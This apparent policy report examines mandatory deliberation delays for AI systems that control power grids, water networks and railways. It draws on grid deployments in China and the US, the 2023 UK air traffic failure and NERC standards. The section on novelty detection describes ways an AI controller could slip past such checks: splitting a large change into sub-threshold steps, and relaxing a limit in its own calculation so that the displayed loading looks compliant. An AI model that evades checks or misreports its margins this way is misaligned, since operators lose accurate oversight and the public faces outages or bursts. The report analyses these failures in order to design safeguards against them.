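# Mandatory deliberation delays for AI controlling public infrastructure

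## How utilities and transport are controlled, and what a waiting rule would add

A mandatory deliberation delay is a proposed safety rule for AI systems that run public infrastructure, such as power grids, water networks and railways. Before taking an unprecedented action, a system would have to wait a set time, or else carry out the action in steps, so that a person or another system could check it and call it off. The rule would apply to AI controllers, meaning AI systems whose outputs change the state of physical equipment, either directly or through an operator who normally follows them.

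One such system runs in Xinchang, a county in China's Zhejiang province. On 12 June 2026, temperatures rose, solar output surged, and the local network went into reverse flow, with surplus local power moving back into the higher-voltage grid. An AI dispatch agent, which the utility State Grid Zhejiang had built with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), ordered hydropower units to stop and changed the operating mode of two 35-kilovolt lines and three 10-kilovolt lines, and the reverse flow ended. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) describes the response as instant and does not mention a dispatcher confirming it.

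Nothing in that account indicates that the combination was new. But suppose no dispatcher in the county had ever used those five line changes and the hydropower stop together, although each was familiar by itself. Should the agent have had to hold its commands for five minutes while someone reviewed them? Five more minutes of reverse flow would probably have done little harm, but if the same agent had been trying to keep an overloaded line from tripping, the delay might have caused a blackout.

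Switching is a good test of the rule because it is both attractive and hard to judge. Opening a line, or splitting the busbar that connects a substation's lines, redirects power at almost no cost. The usual alternative, redispatch, means paying power stations to change their output. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) notes that a large number of switching actions can cut redispatch significantly, but also moves the grid from the fully meshed state that operators understand well into less secure states.

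### Four layers of control

Infrastructure control loops run at very different speeds, so a wait that is harmless in one would be disastrous in another.

| Layer | Time scale | Electricity | Water | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection systems | Milliseconds to a few seconds | A relay opens a circuit breaker on a short circuit | A pressure switch stops a pump that is running dry | Train protection brakes a train that passes a red signal |
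| Automatic regulation | Seconds | Governors adjust generators to hold the frequency | A controller varies pump speed to hold the pressure in a main | Automatic train operation adjusts speed to a set profile |
| Dispatch by operators | Minutes | A dispatcher reroutes power around an overloaded line | An operator feeds a district from another main after a burst | A controller reroutes trains around a failed one |
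| Planning | Hours to days | Engineers schedule generation and switching for tomorrow | Engineers plan overnight pumping to fill reservoirs | Planners fit track closures into the timetable |

Engineers do the deliberating for the two fast layers in advance, so nobody deliberates at the moment of action. A protection system is simple automatic equipment that disconnects or stops plant within a fraction of a second to a few seconds. Engineers test each type before installing it and change its settings only through a formal procedure. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a proposed framework for AI agents in energy systems, points out that in this field the rule always comes before the equipment it authorises.

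A compulsory wait would hardly change planning, because a switching plan that a program draws up in the afternoon for the next day already leaves hours for review. *电力如何被调度？* (经济参考报, 2026) describes a planned division of work at China Southern Power Grid that also separates planning from same-day operation. The day before, the main grid's dispatchers combine the condition and safety limits of the local networks into one overall optimisation. During the day, local dispatchers carry out the result using set strategies and deal with anomalies.

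A waiting rule would constrain dispatch the most. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, which Mussi, Metelli and colleagues wrote with grid, rail and air traffic operators, describes how people do this work now. Grid engineers use their experience to find remedies by hand, then check them in simulation. Railway controllers have minutes to respond to an accident or a technical failure, and from minutes to a few hours for lesser disruptions. In air traffic control, a supervisor decides when to split a sector of airspace in two or merge it with its neighbour.

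All of this takes time, sometimes days. In May 2009, outages on California's high-voltage network caused heavy congestion costs for several days before the system operator found a switching action that relieved them, according to *Enhanced Energy Management System with Corrective Transmission Switching Strategy. Part II* (2018). Such slowness is expensive, but it has also served as an unwritten deliberation delay, because a person spends that time thinking about the action before taking it.

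### Where AI advises and where it acts

As of late 2026, AI is used in every layer except protection, and in most of the other three its role is advisory. Zhang and colleagues keep their agents out of protection and the fastest frequency control, reasoning that these loops need deterministic equipment that can pass a type test, whereas an agent's behaviour varies from run to run.

Just above the protection layer, software already acts without human approval. When a fault hits a local line, "self-healing" systems isolate the damaged stretch and restore supply to the rest. *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型"天璇-灵曦"在深圳运行满周年* (科技日报, 2026) reports that a dispatch model named Lingxi began contributing to Shenzhen's self-healing strategy this year, and that successful restorations on 10-kilovolt equipment there now take 1.5 minutes on average. On 6 September 2026, a 10-kilovolt State Grid Zhejiang line in Shaoxing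 failed, and the switch that should have isolated the fault stuck. Older systems stop when this happens and wait for a crew, but the new one widened the isolated area to the next switch and continued. *开关拒动仍能自动隔离 浙江配网"自愈"能力再升级* (朱 and 钱, 2026) describes what sounds more like a ranked set of fallbacks than a learned policy, but the utility presents removing the pause as the improvement.

The Xinchang agent is unusual among dispatch systems, and Hangzhou's arrangement is more common. A shift leader in Hangzhou facing a possible overload at a 220-kilovolt substation typed the problem into a system named Guangqing, which returned a load map and a plan for moving demand to other supply routes. Dispatchers there base their orders on such plans, which saves at least half an hour over working by hand, according to 张, 张 and 张 (2026), in *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员*. China Daily (2025) describes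 how Qihang, a comparable assistant at Jiaxing's utility, helped a dispatcher deal with a tripped line a few hours after a typhoon came ashore.

The city of Xiong'an has been testing a power dispatch agent since February 2026. When a fault damages several lines at once, the agent can produce ranked plans within a minute, while the older method might take hours. A dispatcher told 李 (2026), in *雄安有个“电力智能管家”*, that every instruction must pass a safety check, be confirmed by a person and be fully logged. 经济参考报's *迎峰度夏迎来“AI调度员” “AI+能源”加速落地应用* (2026) reports that people in the Chinese energy industry expect this pattern, in which AI assists and people decide, to last for a long time.

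American operators are even more cautious. PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, is looking at AI for outage planning, forecasting and operator training. "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid," its chief strategy officer wrote in October (Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). Utilities mostly use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, identifies outputs that nobody can audit as one obstacle to wider use. Financial savings encourage wider use. According to Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, the two American power companies report saving $20 million from AI dispatch optimisation and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting.

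Software now also recommends switching actions to planners of the transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries power over long distances. TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, introduced GridOptions to manage the next day's congestion. The survey *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) lists it as the first tool of its type in use at a transmission operator. As of early 2025, it covered eight substations and was too slow for anything but day-ahead work. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), it showed that even simple switching strategies could cut line congestion by 10 to 20 per cent.

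Agents built on large language models are further from controlling real equipment. They take a goal, choose their own tools and revise their own steps. Zhang and colleagues found that such systems are rare in energy and that the few existing prototypes act only on simulators. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) likewise describes deployment at real transmission operators as challenging. 朱 (2026) reports in *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架* that a team at South China University of Technology proposes introducing these agents in stages, first as specialists in forecasting and fault analysis, then across several control desks, and only at the end for coordinated dispatch under human supervision. The Xinchang agent, by contrast, is based on reinforcement learning, an older and narrower technique.

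Mussi and colleagues describe two designs that railway operators are exploring. In one, AI detects a disruption, reschedules the trains and carries out the new plan by itself, while supervisors adjust its priorities. In the other, controllers and an AI assistant test each other's proposals. Mussi and colleagues also outline a system that could either recommend a new way to divide airspace into sectors or put it into effect automatically.

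Whether an AI advises or acts depends partly on how the operator treats its plans. An operator who studies each plan and rejects some of them is making the decision, but if the operator forwards every plan within seconds, the AI is effectively the controller. The checking is also being automated. A Shenzhen dispatcher used to spend about 30 minutes reviewing one switching order, and Lingxi now does the review in ten-odd seconds, 科技日报 reports. The quicker review may well be better, but it removes half an hour in which a person might have noticed something odd. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study of AI in American infrastructure, expect a broader decline in opportunities for people to intervene in real time or reverse course. A deliberation delay would restore some of that time, but only for the actions that seem to need it.

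### Time available and safe hold

Whether a wait is safe depends first on the time between when an action is needed and when it is too late to prevent the harm. Mussi and colleagues describe operators' version of that end point, the Last Time To Decide, which is the deadline minus the action's lead time.

In a hypothetical case, an overload alarm sounds at 14:00 for a power line that is heating and sagging. The line's protection will disconnect it at 14:20 unless power is rerouted. Rerouting takes six minutes from the first command, so that command must be given by 14:14, fourteen minutes after the alarm. A ten-minute mandatory delay would leave enough time to reroute the power, but a fifteen-minute delay would guarantee the disconnection.

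The time available for review depends on how early somebody sees the problem, as well as on the equipment. The Xiong'an agent forecasts the state of the grid up to 48 hours ahead. If a forecast at noon had shown the 14:00 overload, the controller could have proposed its remedy two hours ahead, leaving time for even a slow human review. A delay rule gives operators a reason to invest in forecasting, and gives designers a reason to make AI controllers announce unusual plans early.

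The other basic notion is the safe hold, a state in which the system can wait for a decision without the danger growing. A train can wait at a red signal with the track behind it protected. A water network can wait while its reservoirs hold enough to cover demand, and an aircraft can circle until fuel runs low. A power grid cannot pause, because generation has to match demand continuously. Its nearest equivalent is a condition engineers call N-1 secure, in which the grid could lose any single line or generator and still stay within its limits. A grid in that condition can usually wait some minutes for a better plan, but one that is already losing generators cannot. There is no safe hold in the last stage of a collapse such as the Iberian blackout of 2025.

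Even a good hold is safe for only a limited time. Reservoirs drain, and passengers in a stopped train grow hot and start to open doors. A rule that relies on a hold therefore has to specify how long the hold lasts and who is watching it.

### The four parts of a deliberation delay

A deliberation delay is a required minimum time between an AI controller's decision to act and the action, during which the action can be checked and cancelled. A regulator or operator writing such a rule has to decide what triggers the delay, how long it lasts, what is done during it, and what happens when it ends.

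The proposed rule applies to unprecedented actions, meaning those the controller has neither been tested on nor taken before, either at all or under the current system conditions. In Xinchang, the rule might apply because the agent's log contains no earlier use of those five line settings together, or none with the hydropower units stopped.

The delay can be a fixed number of minutes or a share of the time available. A fixed number is easier to audit, but in many cases it will be too short for a person to understand a complicated plan or too long when an overload is escalating quickly.

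A delay helps only if the proposed action is checked before the delay ends. For a switching sequence, the check has to cover every intermediate state as well as the final one. One of the failures Zhang and colleagues predict is a sequence that ends in an N-1 secure state but breaches the limits in an intermediate state. A check that simulates only the final state would pass this sequence.

Drafting choices matter most at the end of the delay. The rule can let the action go ahead unless somebody has cancelled it, which suits cases where inaction is dangerous and the checker may be busy. Alternatively, it can let the action lapse unless somebody has confirmed it, which suits cases where the system can safely hold its current state. Either way, the controller has to recalculate before acting, because clouds have moved and demand has changed since it made its decision. If the new answer differs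 from the old one, the rule must also specify whether the delay restarts. Restarting it after every change could keep a controller waiting all afternoon on a day of broken cloud, while never restarting it would let the controller substitute an action that nobody has checked.

Human approval, rate limits and shutdown resemble a deliberation delay but don't do the same job. Human approval has no fixed time. The Xiong'an dispatcher who must confirm each instruction may take an hour or half a second, and half a second is more likely under pressure. A delay guarantees a minimum time for thought but doesn't by itself require anyone's consent, though a rule could require both. A rate limit, such as a cap on how fast a power station may change its output, slows routine actions as well as unusual ones, and most of the actions it slows need no scrutiny. Shutdown ends the AI's control altogether, which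 helps only if somebody can take over. Zhang and colleagues would require regular drills in which operators withdraw the agent and measure whether the staff on duty can do its work within the original time scale, because that skill decays unnoticed while everything goes well. A deliberation delay holds back one action while the AI keeps controlling everything else. Staged commitment, the alternative in the proposed rule, lets the AI start at once but in steps, each of which can be checked and reversed before the next begins.

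### Whose deliberation the time serves

"Deliberation" can mean more computation by the same AI, a check by another system, or thought by a person. Each needs a different amount of time and catches different mistakes.

The same AI can do more computation quickly. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) demonstrated an assistant that found switching remedies on a test grid in under a second, including a check of whether the grid could survive a further failure after the switching. A few more seconds would let such a system search more widely, but would not correct a faulty sensor or a wrong assumption in its model of the grid, because the longer search starts from the same data.

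A second system can catch those errors if it is truly separate. The standard check is contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of each important line or generator in turn. *Real-Time Contingency Analysis with Corrective Transmission Switching* (Li, Sahraei-Ardakani and colleagues, 2016) reported that a version that also looked for switching remedies worked through the whole PJM grid in about five minutes on an ordinary desktop computer. That is fast enough to provide a useful machine check on most dispatch decisions. Separation is harder than it sounds, however. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that finds its problem has no solution and relaxes a constraint to get one. If the checker takes its constraints from the agent, it compares the plan with the relaxed problem and finds nothing wrong. The second system therefore needs its own copy of the limits and, preferably, its own measurements.

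People are the slowest checkers, but they know things that neither program contains. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) reports that German transmission operators reviewed switching plans that an optimisation program had computed for past situations on their grid. They found all the plans plausible at first sight, pending further assessment, but said some would not always be worth the effort, for instance of coordinating with power plant staff, which a power-flow model does not account for. But people can review only what the system makes intelligible. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Ten minutes to review an unexplained list of switch positions would provide little protection.

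Human attention is also scarce. Daytime grid dispatch runs on a cycle of about fifteen minutes, and Zhang and colleagues argue that a person who must digest every output of an agent in that time becomes the bottleneck. A delay meant for human thought can work only if it applies rarely, to the few actions an operator has good reason to examine, so the rule depends heavily on how well its trigger selects those actions.

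## What makes an action unprecedented

Taken literally, a rule that delays unprecedented actions would delay almost everything an AI controller does. No two afternoons on a power grid have exactly the same demand, sunshine and lines in service, so the controller issues every command under new conditions. A usable rule needs a measure of how much an action differs from anything the controller has done or passed tests on, and a threshold above which the delay applies.

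### New actions, new conditions and new combinations

Sometimes an action is new even though conditions are ordinary. A water controller that has always met the morning peak by starting pumps might instead open a valve to a neighbouring district while demand, pressure and reservoir levels are at their usual values. This is easy to spot because the log contains no earlier use of the valve.

A familiar action is harder to recognize as unprecedented when only the conditions are new. Suppose a grid controller has opened a line two hundred times to relieve a substation, always with both transformers in service. With one transformer out for repair, the same command could overload the other. The two hundred logged successes are not good evidence that the command is safe in this condition.

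Ordinary events take grids outside the conditions engineers have studied. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, FERC (2013), gives the examples of demand exceeding the forecast and a line or generator failing after engineers have finished the day-ahead study. Before the blackout of 8 September 2011 in Arizona and Southern California, one utility, the Imperial Irrigation District, had made no updated study for the day and relied on an older one that did not match the day's demand and generation.

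A combination can be new even though every step in it is familiar, as in the hypothetical version of the Xinchang case. A network with 100 switches has 100 single operations but about 75 million ways to choose five of them, so testing and experience can cover only a small fraction. Most of these combinations are harmless because the switches are far apart and barely affect each other. A simulation can separate them from the rest. If opening line A adds 10 megawatts to a third line, and opening line B adds 15, then opening both should add about 25. If the simulation of both together gives 60, the steps interact, and experience with each one alone is a poor guide to their combined effect.

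Precedent also applies only to a particular version of a controller. Zhang and colleagues would revalidate an agent's level of autonomy whenever its memory or tools change, because the changed system is not the one that passed the tests. They would also base increases in autonomy on evidence from rare operating conditions rather than accumulated running hours. Ten thousand hours of normal operation give a controller experience only with normal conditions, but an operator will depend on it most in a storm.

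### Novelty, irreversibility and size of consequence

Whether an action is new does not determine whether it is dangerous. On a mild night with light demand, for example, a grid controller might close a switch between two busbars that it has never closed before. The action is new, but nobody loses power and the controller can open the switch again a minute later.

A water controller opens a valve every Tuesday to flush sediment from a dead-end main. This is irreversible because the water runs into a drain, but it is routine and the loss is small. A rail controller might move all traffic on a four-track main line onto two tracks every Saturday night so that crews can work on the other two. This affects thousands of passengers, but the staff have done it hundreds of times and can reopen the tracks.

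Novelty matters because a controller's record, which is evidence of how often it makes mistakes, may not apply to a new action. Irreversibility and size matter because they determine how much harm a mistake would do. A rule triggered by novelty alone would hold up the harmless busbar switch, and one triggered by size alone would hold up the railway every Saturday. A deliberation delay makes more sense when an action is new and also either large or hard to reverse, with other new actions merely logged. Familiar but dangerous actions need safeguards too, but operators can design those in advance because they know the actions are coming.

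### The UK air traffic failure of 28 August 2023

A failure in British air traffic control shows how ordinary features can combine into something new, and how much depends on the way a system responds. The software was conventional, not AI. It belonged to NATS, the company that controls en-route air traffic over the UK, and converted airlines' flight plans into the data that controllers see on their screens. The official account is the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel wrote for the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK regulator.

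At 08:32 on a public holiday, the system received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan complied with the international format. Eurocontrol, the body that distributes flight plans in Europe, had added extra waypoints to it, as it routinely does. The software found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and then looked for the point where it would leave. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

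The software had therefore computed a flight that left UK airspace long before entering it. It registered a critical error and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, so that no corrupt data would reach air traffic controllers. The backup took over, ran identical software on the same plan, and disconnected itself too. All this took about 20 seconds. Staff then had to enter plans by hand, processing about 60 an hour instead of the 800 typical of a busy period.

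| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | The flight plan arrives and both systems stop |
| 08:59 | An engineer on site tries to restart the software |
| 11:00 | NATS limits traffic to 360 flights an hour across UK airspace |
| 12:30 | The limit falls to 60 an hour |
| 12:39 | Engineers call the software's manufacturer |
| 12:58 | The manufacturer tells staff how to isolate the plan |
| 13:00 | The limit falls to 30 an hour |
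| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 15:24 | NATS begins to ease the limits |
| 18:03 | The last limit ends |

The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, about 95,000 had delays of more than three hours, and at least another 300,000 had shorter delays. The panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. It found no safety incidents directly caused by the failure.

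According to its own investigation, NATS had processed over 15 million flight plans with this system since 2018. The system stopped only because one plan combined six features, none of which was alarming by itself. More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share an abbreviation with another, and the same flight had flown slightly different tracks on other days without trouble.

NATS told the panel that it was impractical for the software to set the one plan aside and carry on. The error had stopped the software from completing the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue, and the software could not detect whether the fault affected one plan or many. The manufacturer added that later messages amend earlier ones, so losing a message could corrupt the updates that followed. Stopping everything also raised an alarm and brought in an engineer.

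The panel was not persuaded, and later evidence supports its view. In June 2024, NATS tested the original 2018 version of the software and found that this version would have detected that the result was nonsensical, sent the plan to staff for manual entry and continued processing the others. The manufacturer had largely rewritten the software in 2021, and the new version lacked that check. Setting the plan aside was therefore feasible, and the older version's good record did not guarantee that the newer one would be as reliable.

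Staff would have had plenty of time to enter the one problem flight plan by hand, because the system normally supplied flight data four hours before air traffic controllers needed it. Stopping the whole system instead made the problem plan harder to find. The plan stayed at the front of an upstream queue, so each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the same plan and stopped again. The log did not identify which plan was responsible.

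NATS's worry about a wider fault is still partly justified. If the software itself is broken, setting aside one item at a time lets it keep making errors that nobody has noticed. Setting aside the first few items, but stopping if their number rises quickly, would deal with much of this risk. For an AI controller, the equivalent is to hold the unprecedented action while continuing with routine ones, and to withdraw the controller only if it keeps proposing actions far outside its experience.

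### How a rule could detect novelty

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what each alarm triggers. Suppose NATS had used a novelty detector that wrongly flagged one flight plan in 10,000. Over 15 million plans, it would have raised 1,500 false alarms in just under five years, or less than one a day. Hardly anyone would have noticed if each alarm had sent one plan to a clerk, but if each had stopped the system, the UK would have lost automatic processing on about five days in every six.

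The simplest way to detect an unprecedented action is to list every command that the AI controller may issue without waiting and delay any other command. Such a list is easy to audit. False alarms typically come from administrative changes. For example, if a crew replaces a valve and the new valve has a new number in the database, the weekly flushing counts as unprecedented. The list typically misses familiar commands issued in a new condition or combination. All the Xinchang agent's commands could have been on it. Zhang and colleagues would authorise the combinations that an agent's tools make possible instead of listing the tools, much as engineers recalculate protection settings after changing a circuit. Combinations are the right thing to authorise, but there are 75 million ways to choose five switches, so engineers would have to describe the permitted combinations by their effects instead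 of listing them.

A tested operating envelope classifies an action by the conditions in which it is taken. Engineers record the range of each important quantity during testing, such as demand between 40 and 90 megawatts and air temperature between −5 and 35 degrees. When any quantity is outside its range, every action counts as unprecedented. False alarms typically occur on the hottest day of the year, when the temperature reaches 36 degrees and the rule delays harmless commands while the control room is busiest. The rule typically misses new combinations of quantities that are each within range, such as low demand and strong sun with a line out of service. With 20 quantities, there are more than a million ways to set each one near the top or bottom of its range, and testing will have covered few of them.

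Statistical distance takes account of how quantities move together. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which for two quantities is:

d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

Here x and y are the two readings, in standard deviations from their averages, and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose the flows on two parallel lines usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, the distance is about 2, which is unremarkable. If one is two above and the other two below, the distance is about 9, which would be extraordinarily rare given past data. An envelope does not distinguish these cases, because each reading is within its normal range.

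A large distance from the reference data may have an ordinary cause. False alarms typically come from a failed meter or a new solar farm that has harmlessly changed the usual flows. The detector typically misses small differences in the data that have serious effects, such as one open breaker among a thousand or the three letters DVL in a flight plan. It can also miss slow changes, because if the operator keeps updating the reference data, a condition that develops over several months becomes part of what the detector treats as normal.

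Disagreement among models measures more directly what matters, which is whether anyone can predict the action's effect. An operator trains several models on different samples of past data and has each one predict the result. If five models predict that a line's loading after switching will be between 70 and 73 per cent, the action probably resembles cases in their training data, however unusual it looks. If the predictions range from 64 to 93 per cent, it probably has no close precedent there. False alarms typically occur on days of broken cloud, when the models give different predictions of solar output that has little bearing on the command. The method typically misses an unprecedented action when all the models were trained on the same records or contain the same wrong assumption, and so give the same wrong answer.

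The UK failure is an extreme case of that last problem, because the primary and backup systems ran the same code. A backup with different code might have found the correct exit point, and the mismatch between the two systems would have pointed to the flight plan as the source of the problem. According to the CAA panel, NATS uses diverse software in its most safety-critical systems, such as radar, but regarded cost as the main obstacle to wider use. The manufacturer accepted in hindsight that the design should have kept the backup from receiving data that had already stopped the primary.

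None of these methods would work well as the only trigger. Delaying an action whenever any of them raises an alarm adds up their false alarms, while delaying it only when all of them do adds up their misses. A sensible arrangement would use the list for new commands, statistical distance for new conditions, and disagreement about the outcome to decide which flagged actions a person should review. A cruder check, that an aircraft cannot leave an area before entering it, caught the bad result on 28 August. Such physical plausibility checks don't measure novelty, but they take little computation and catch some of the actions that novelty detectors miss.

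### Splitting, relaxing and doing nothing

Even a good detector can miss an unprecedented change if the rule applies it only to individual steps. Suppose a water utility treats any pressure change above 0.5 bar as unprecedented, and its AI controller raises the pressure in an old main from 4 bar to 7 in six steps of half a bar. No step counts as unprecedented, but the total increase may burst the pipe. If training rewards quick results and large changes bring a delay, small steps will score better and the controller will learn to take them, even without any intent to evade the rule.

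The remedy is to measure the total change since somebody last checked, instead of the change since the previous command. In the example, the second step would bring the total to 1 bar and trigger the delay. A fixed time window is weaker, because a controller that moves half a bar a day never exceeds a daily limit. The reference point also has to allow for normal cycles. If a reservoir falls three metres every day and refills every night, its level should be compared with the usual level at that hour. If two controllers can each make half of a change, the total has to cover the whole network.

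Blackouts have built up in a similar way without any AI. Grid operators distinguish between critical limits, where a breach could black out a wide area, and lesser ones, where a breach should cause only local damage. FERC points out that both the 2003 blackout in the north-east and the 2011 one in the south-west began when the grid exceeded a lesser limit. More such breaches followed until the failures cascaded. Splitting differs from staged commitment, in which the controller declares the whole change at the start, though the physical steps may be identical.

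A controller can also make a new plan look compliant by changing the limit. Suppose it cannot find a plan that keeps a line below its limit of 100 megawatts. It raises the limit to 115 in its own calculation and finds a plan that puts 112 megawatts on the line. Its display now shows the line at 97 per cent of capacity. Zhang and colleagues warn of this constraint relaxation, which an envelope expressed as a percentage of the limit would not detect.

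The definition of an unprecedented action can cover this case if it counts any change to a limit as a separate action. Some relaxations would then have precedent, since operators let lines run above their continuous rating for short periods under approved procedures. Relaxations without precedent would trigger the delay. Where the controller's limit differs from the operator's, the checker should use the stricter one. NERC's North American grid standard, *Transmission Operations*, similarly requires human operators to work to the most restrictive limit when operating limits differ.

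Omissions are the hardest case. A controller that has started a second pump at five o'clock every evening for three years might one evening leave it off. A rule that only checks commands would miss this because the controller issued none, and by nine the reservoir could be too low. To catch the omission, the rule must predict what the controller would normally do in the current conditions and raise an alarm if the controller doesn't do it. A delay is useless because delaying an omission only prolongs it. The operator has to decide in advance which omissions should trigger the usual action by default and which should only alert a person. Starting the pump automatically would be right if the controller had misread a level sensor, but wrong if it had detected a burst main.

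Stopping can also be unprecedented. On 28 August 2023, a system that had caused no delays in nearly five years went out of service. This departed from its record far more than the unusual flight plan did, but its designers had classed stopping as the safe response, so nothing prompted anyone to examine it in advance.

### The grid rule that set a deadline

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid standards, once set a deadline for responding to novel conditions, the opposite of a deliberation delay. It defined an "unknown operating state" as one for which nobody had determined valid operating limits. Under requirement R4 of its standard TOP-004-2, an operator who entered such a state had to treat it as an emergency and return the grid to proven limits within 30 minutes.

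The rule made sense because it is not safe to leave a grid in an unstudied condition. Nobody knows whether the grid could survive the loss of another line, which may happen at any moment, so the risk accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. R4 therefore set a maximum time for remaining in that condition, whereas a deliberation delay sets a minimum time before taking a new action.

R4 no longer applies. FERC's *Order No. 817* (2015) approved the revised standards that replaced it. NERC's *Project 2014-03* (2014), which compares the old requirements with the new, explains the reasoning. Operators would have to reassess the grid from live data at least every 30 minutes, so the drafters believed operators would always have valid limits and the unknown state would no longer occur. TOP-001-6, a later version of the replacement standard, keeps the half-hourly assessment. It also requires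 operators to start a prepared plan when the grid exceeds a limit, and forbids them to stay beyond a critical limit for longer than the time set for that limit, which can be less than 30 minutes.

The drafters' confidence was only partly justified. Frequent assessment solves the problem of outdated studies, which the Imperial Irrigation District had in 2011. It does not help if the assessment tools fail, as in 2003, when the failure of control computers and alarm systems contributed directly to operators' poor grasp of what was happening. It also does not correct errors in the grid model, so a program that reruns a wrong model every half hour keeps producing wrong limits. An operator in either position is in an unknown state, whether or not the standard uses a term for it.

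A badly drafted waiting rule for an AI controller would conflict with these deadlines. If the rule counted a familiar action in a new condition as unprecedented, it would delay every action in a condition that nobody has studied, including the actions that lead back to safety. The grid would then stay longest in the conditions that R4 required operators to leave.

The delay rule can account for whether an action moves the grid toward or away from conditions engineers have already studied. An action that returns the grid to such a condition should go ahead after a brief machine check, or immediately if time is short. An action that moves it further away should wait for the full delay. The delay, including any restart, must also fit within the time available.

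A controller with no valid limits may misjudge which actions lead back to familiar conditions. R4 partly addressed this by referring to limits that had already proved reliable. Operators could keep a short list of studied fallback conditions, each with a tested route to it, and update the list whenever equipment goes out of service. An AI controller in unfamiliar conditions could then follow one of those routes immediately, but would have to wait before trying anything more inventive.

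## When waiting is worth its cost

A delay long enough to catch a bad action also holds up good ones, so whoever sets its length has to weigh the harm it prevents against the harm it causes. A wait of length t pays if:

p × q(t) × L > c(t)

Here p is the chance that the action is seriously wrong, and q(t) is the chance that the wait leads somebody to stop it if it is wrong. L is the loss that stopping it avoids. The expected harm from waiting, c(t), includes the damage that builds up during the wait and the benefit lost when reviewers block a good action by mistake.

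### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an AI controller proposes a switching plan that has a 2 per cent chance of causing a blackout. A reviewer would catch half of such mistakes during the delay, and stopping one saves $50 million. The delay is then worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $50 million, or $500,000.

If waiting costs $10,000 a minute because the operator is paying power stations to relieve the congestion, $500,000 covers 50 minutes. If waiting costs $1 million a minute because part of a city has already lost supply, it covers 30 seconds. A reviewer would barely have time to open the plan in 30 seconds, so q would be near zero instead of 0.5, and the wait would be worth almost nothing.

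For a routine plan, p might be 1 in 10,000. The same wait would then be worth $2,500, which pays for only 15 seconds of delay even at the lower cost. This is the economic reason for limiting the delay to unprecedented actions.

Nobody knows p for an unprecedented action, but an operator can work out how large p must be to justify a wait. A ten-minute wait at $10,000 a minute costs $100,000. If q is 0.5 and L is $50 million, the wait is worth its cost when p is above 0.4 per cent. Engineers who could not defend an exact figure for p may still agree that an untried plan is riskier than that.

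L is smaller than the full cost of the mistake if cancelling the plan leaves the original problem in place. For example, if the bad plan would cost $60 million and leaving the overload in place would cost $10 million, L is $50 million.

The longest worthwhile wait is shorter if reviewers wrongly block some good plans. Suppose they also reject 2 per cent of good plans, and a good plan is worth $5 million. These rejections cost an average of $98,000 (0.98 × 0.02 × $5 million). That leaves about $402,000 to cover the cost of delay, enough for a wait of 40 minutes instead of 50.

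A wait that passes the test may still be too long. Reviewers find the obvious mistakes first and miss some mistakes however long they look. Suppose q(t) = 0.6 × (1 − e^(−t/10)), with t in minutes, which rises quickly and then levels off at 0.6. Leaving aside wrong rejections, the net benefit at $10,000 a minute peaks after about 18 minutes, when q reaches 0.5 and the wait is worth roughly $320,000 more than it costs. A 50-minute wait is worth only $96,000 more than it costs. If waiting costs more than $60,000 a minute, no wait is worth its cost. Real reviewers also need a minute or two to read a plan before they can object to it, so a very short compulsory wait adds cost without catching any mistakes.

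The harm from waiting rarely builds up evenly. In the earlier case of the overloaded line, whose protection would disconnect it 20 minutes after the alarm, waiting does little harm for the first 14 minutes, but waiting any longer means losing the line. In a safe hold, c(t) stays close to zero until the hold runs out, so even a small chance of a serious mistake can justify using most of the hold for review.

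### Irreversible actions and new information

Economists have studied a similar problem in decisions about whether to build on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry, in separate work the same year, showed that keeping the land wild has an extra value if development is permanent and its true costs may become clearer later. This extra is called quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of what a decision-maker can learn by delaying an irreversible commitment. It can justify postponing a project even when the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. The result holds even if the decision-maker is not risk-averse.

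In this example, again with invented numbers, an AI controls the gates of a reservoir above a town, and there is an even chance that a storm will arrive. Opening the gates now to make room for floodwater would prevent $10 million of damage if the storm comes but waste $4 million of water if it doesn't, so it is worth $3 million on average. In an hour, a new forecast will settle whether the storm is coming. Opening the gates then would prevent only $9 million of damage, but the AI would open them only if they were needed, so waiting is worth $4.5 million on average.

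The table shows how the answer changes when one feature of the case changes.

| Situation | Value of opening now | Value of waiting an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The case as described | $3.0 million | $4.5 million |
| Operators can recover the water for $0.5 million | $4.75 million | $4.5 million |
| No new forecast is due | $3.0 million | $2.5 million |
| Opening in an hour would prevent only $4 million of damage | $3.0 million | $2.0 million |

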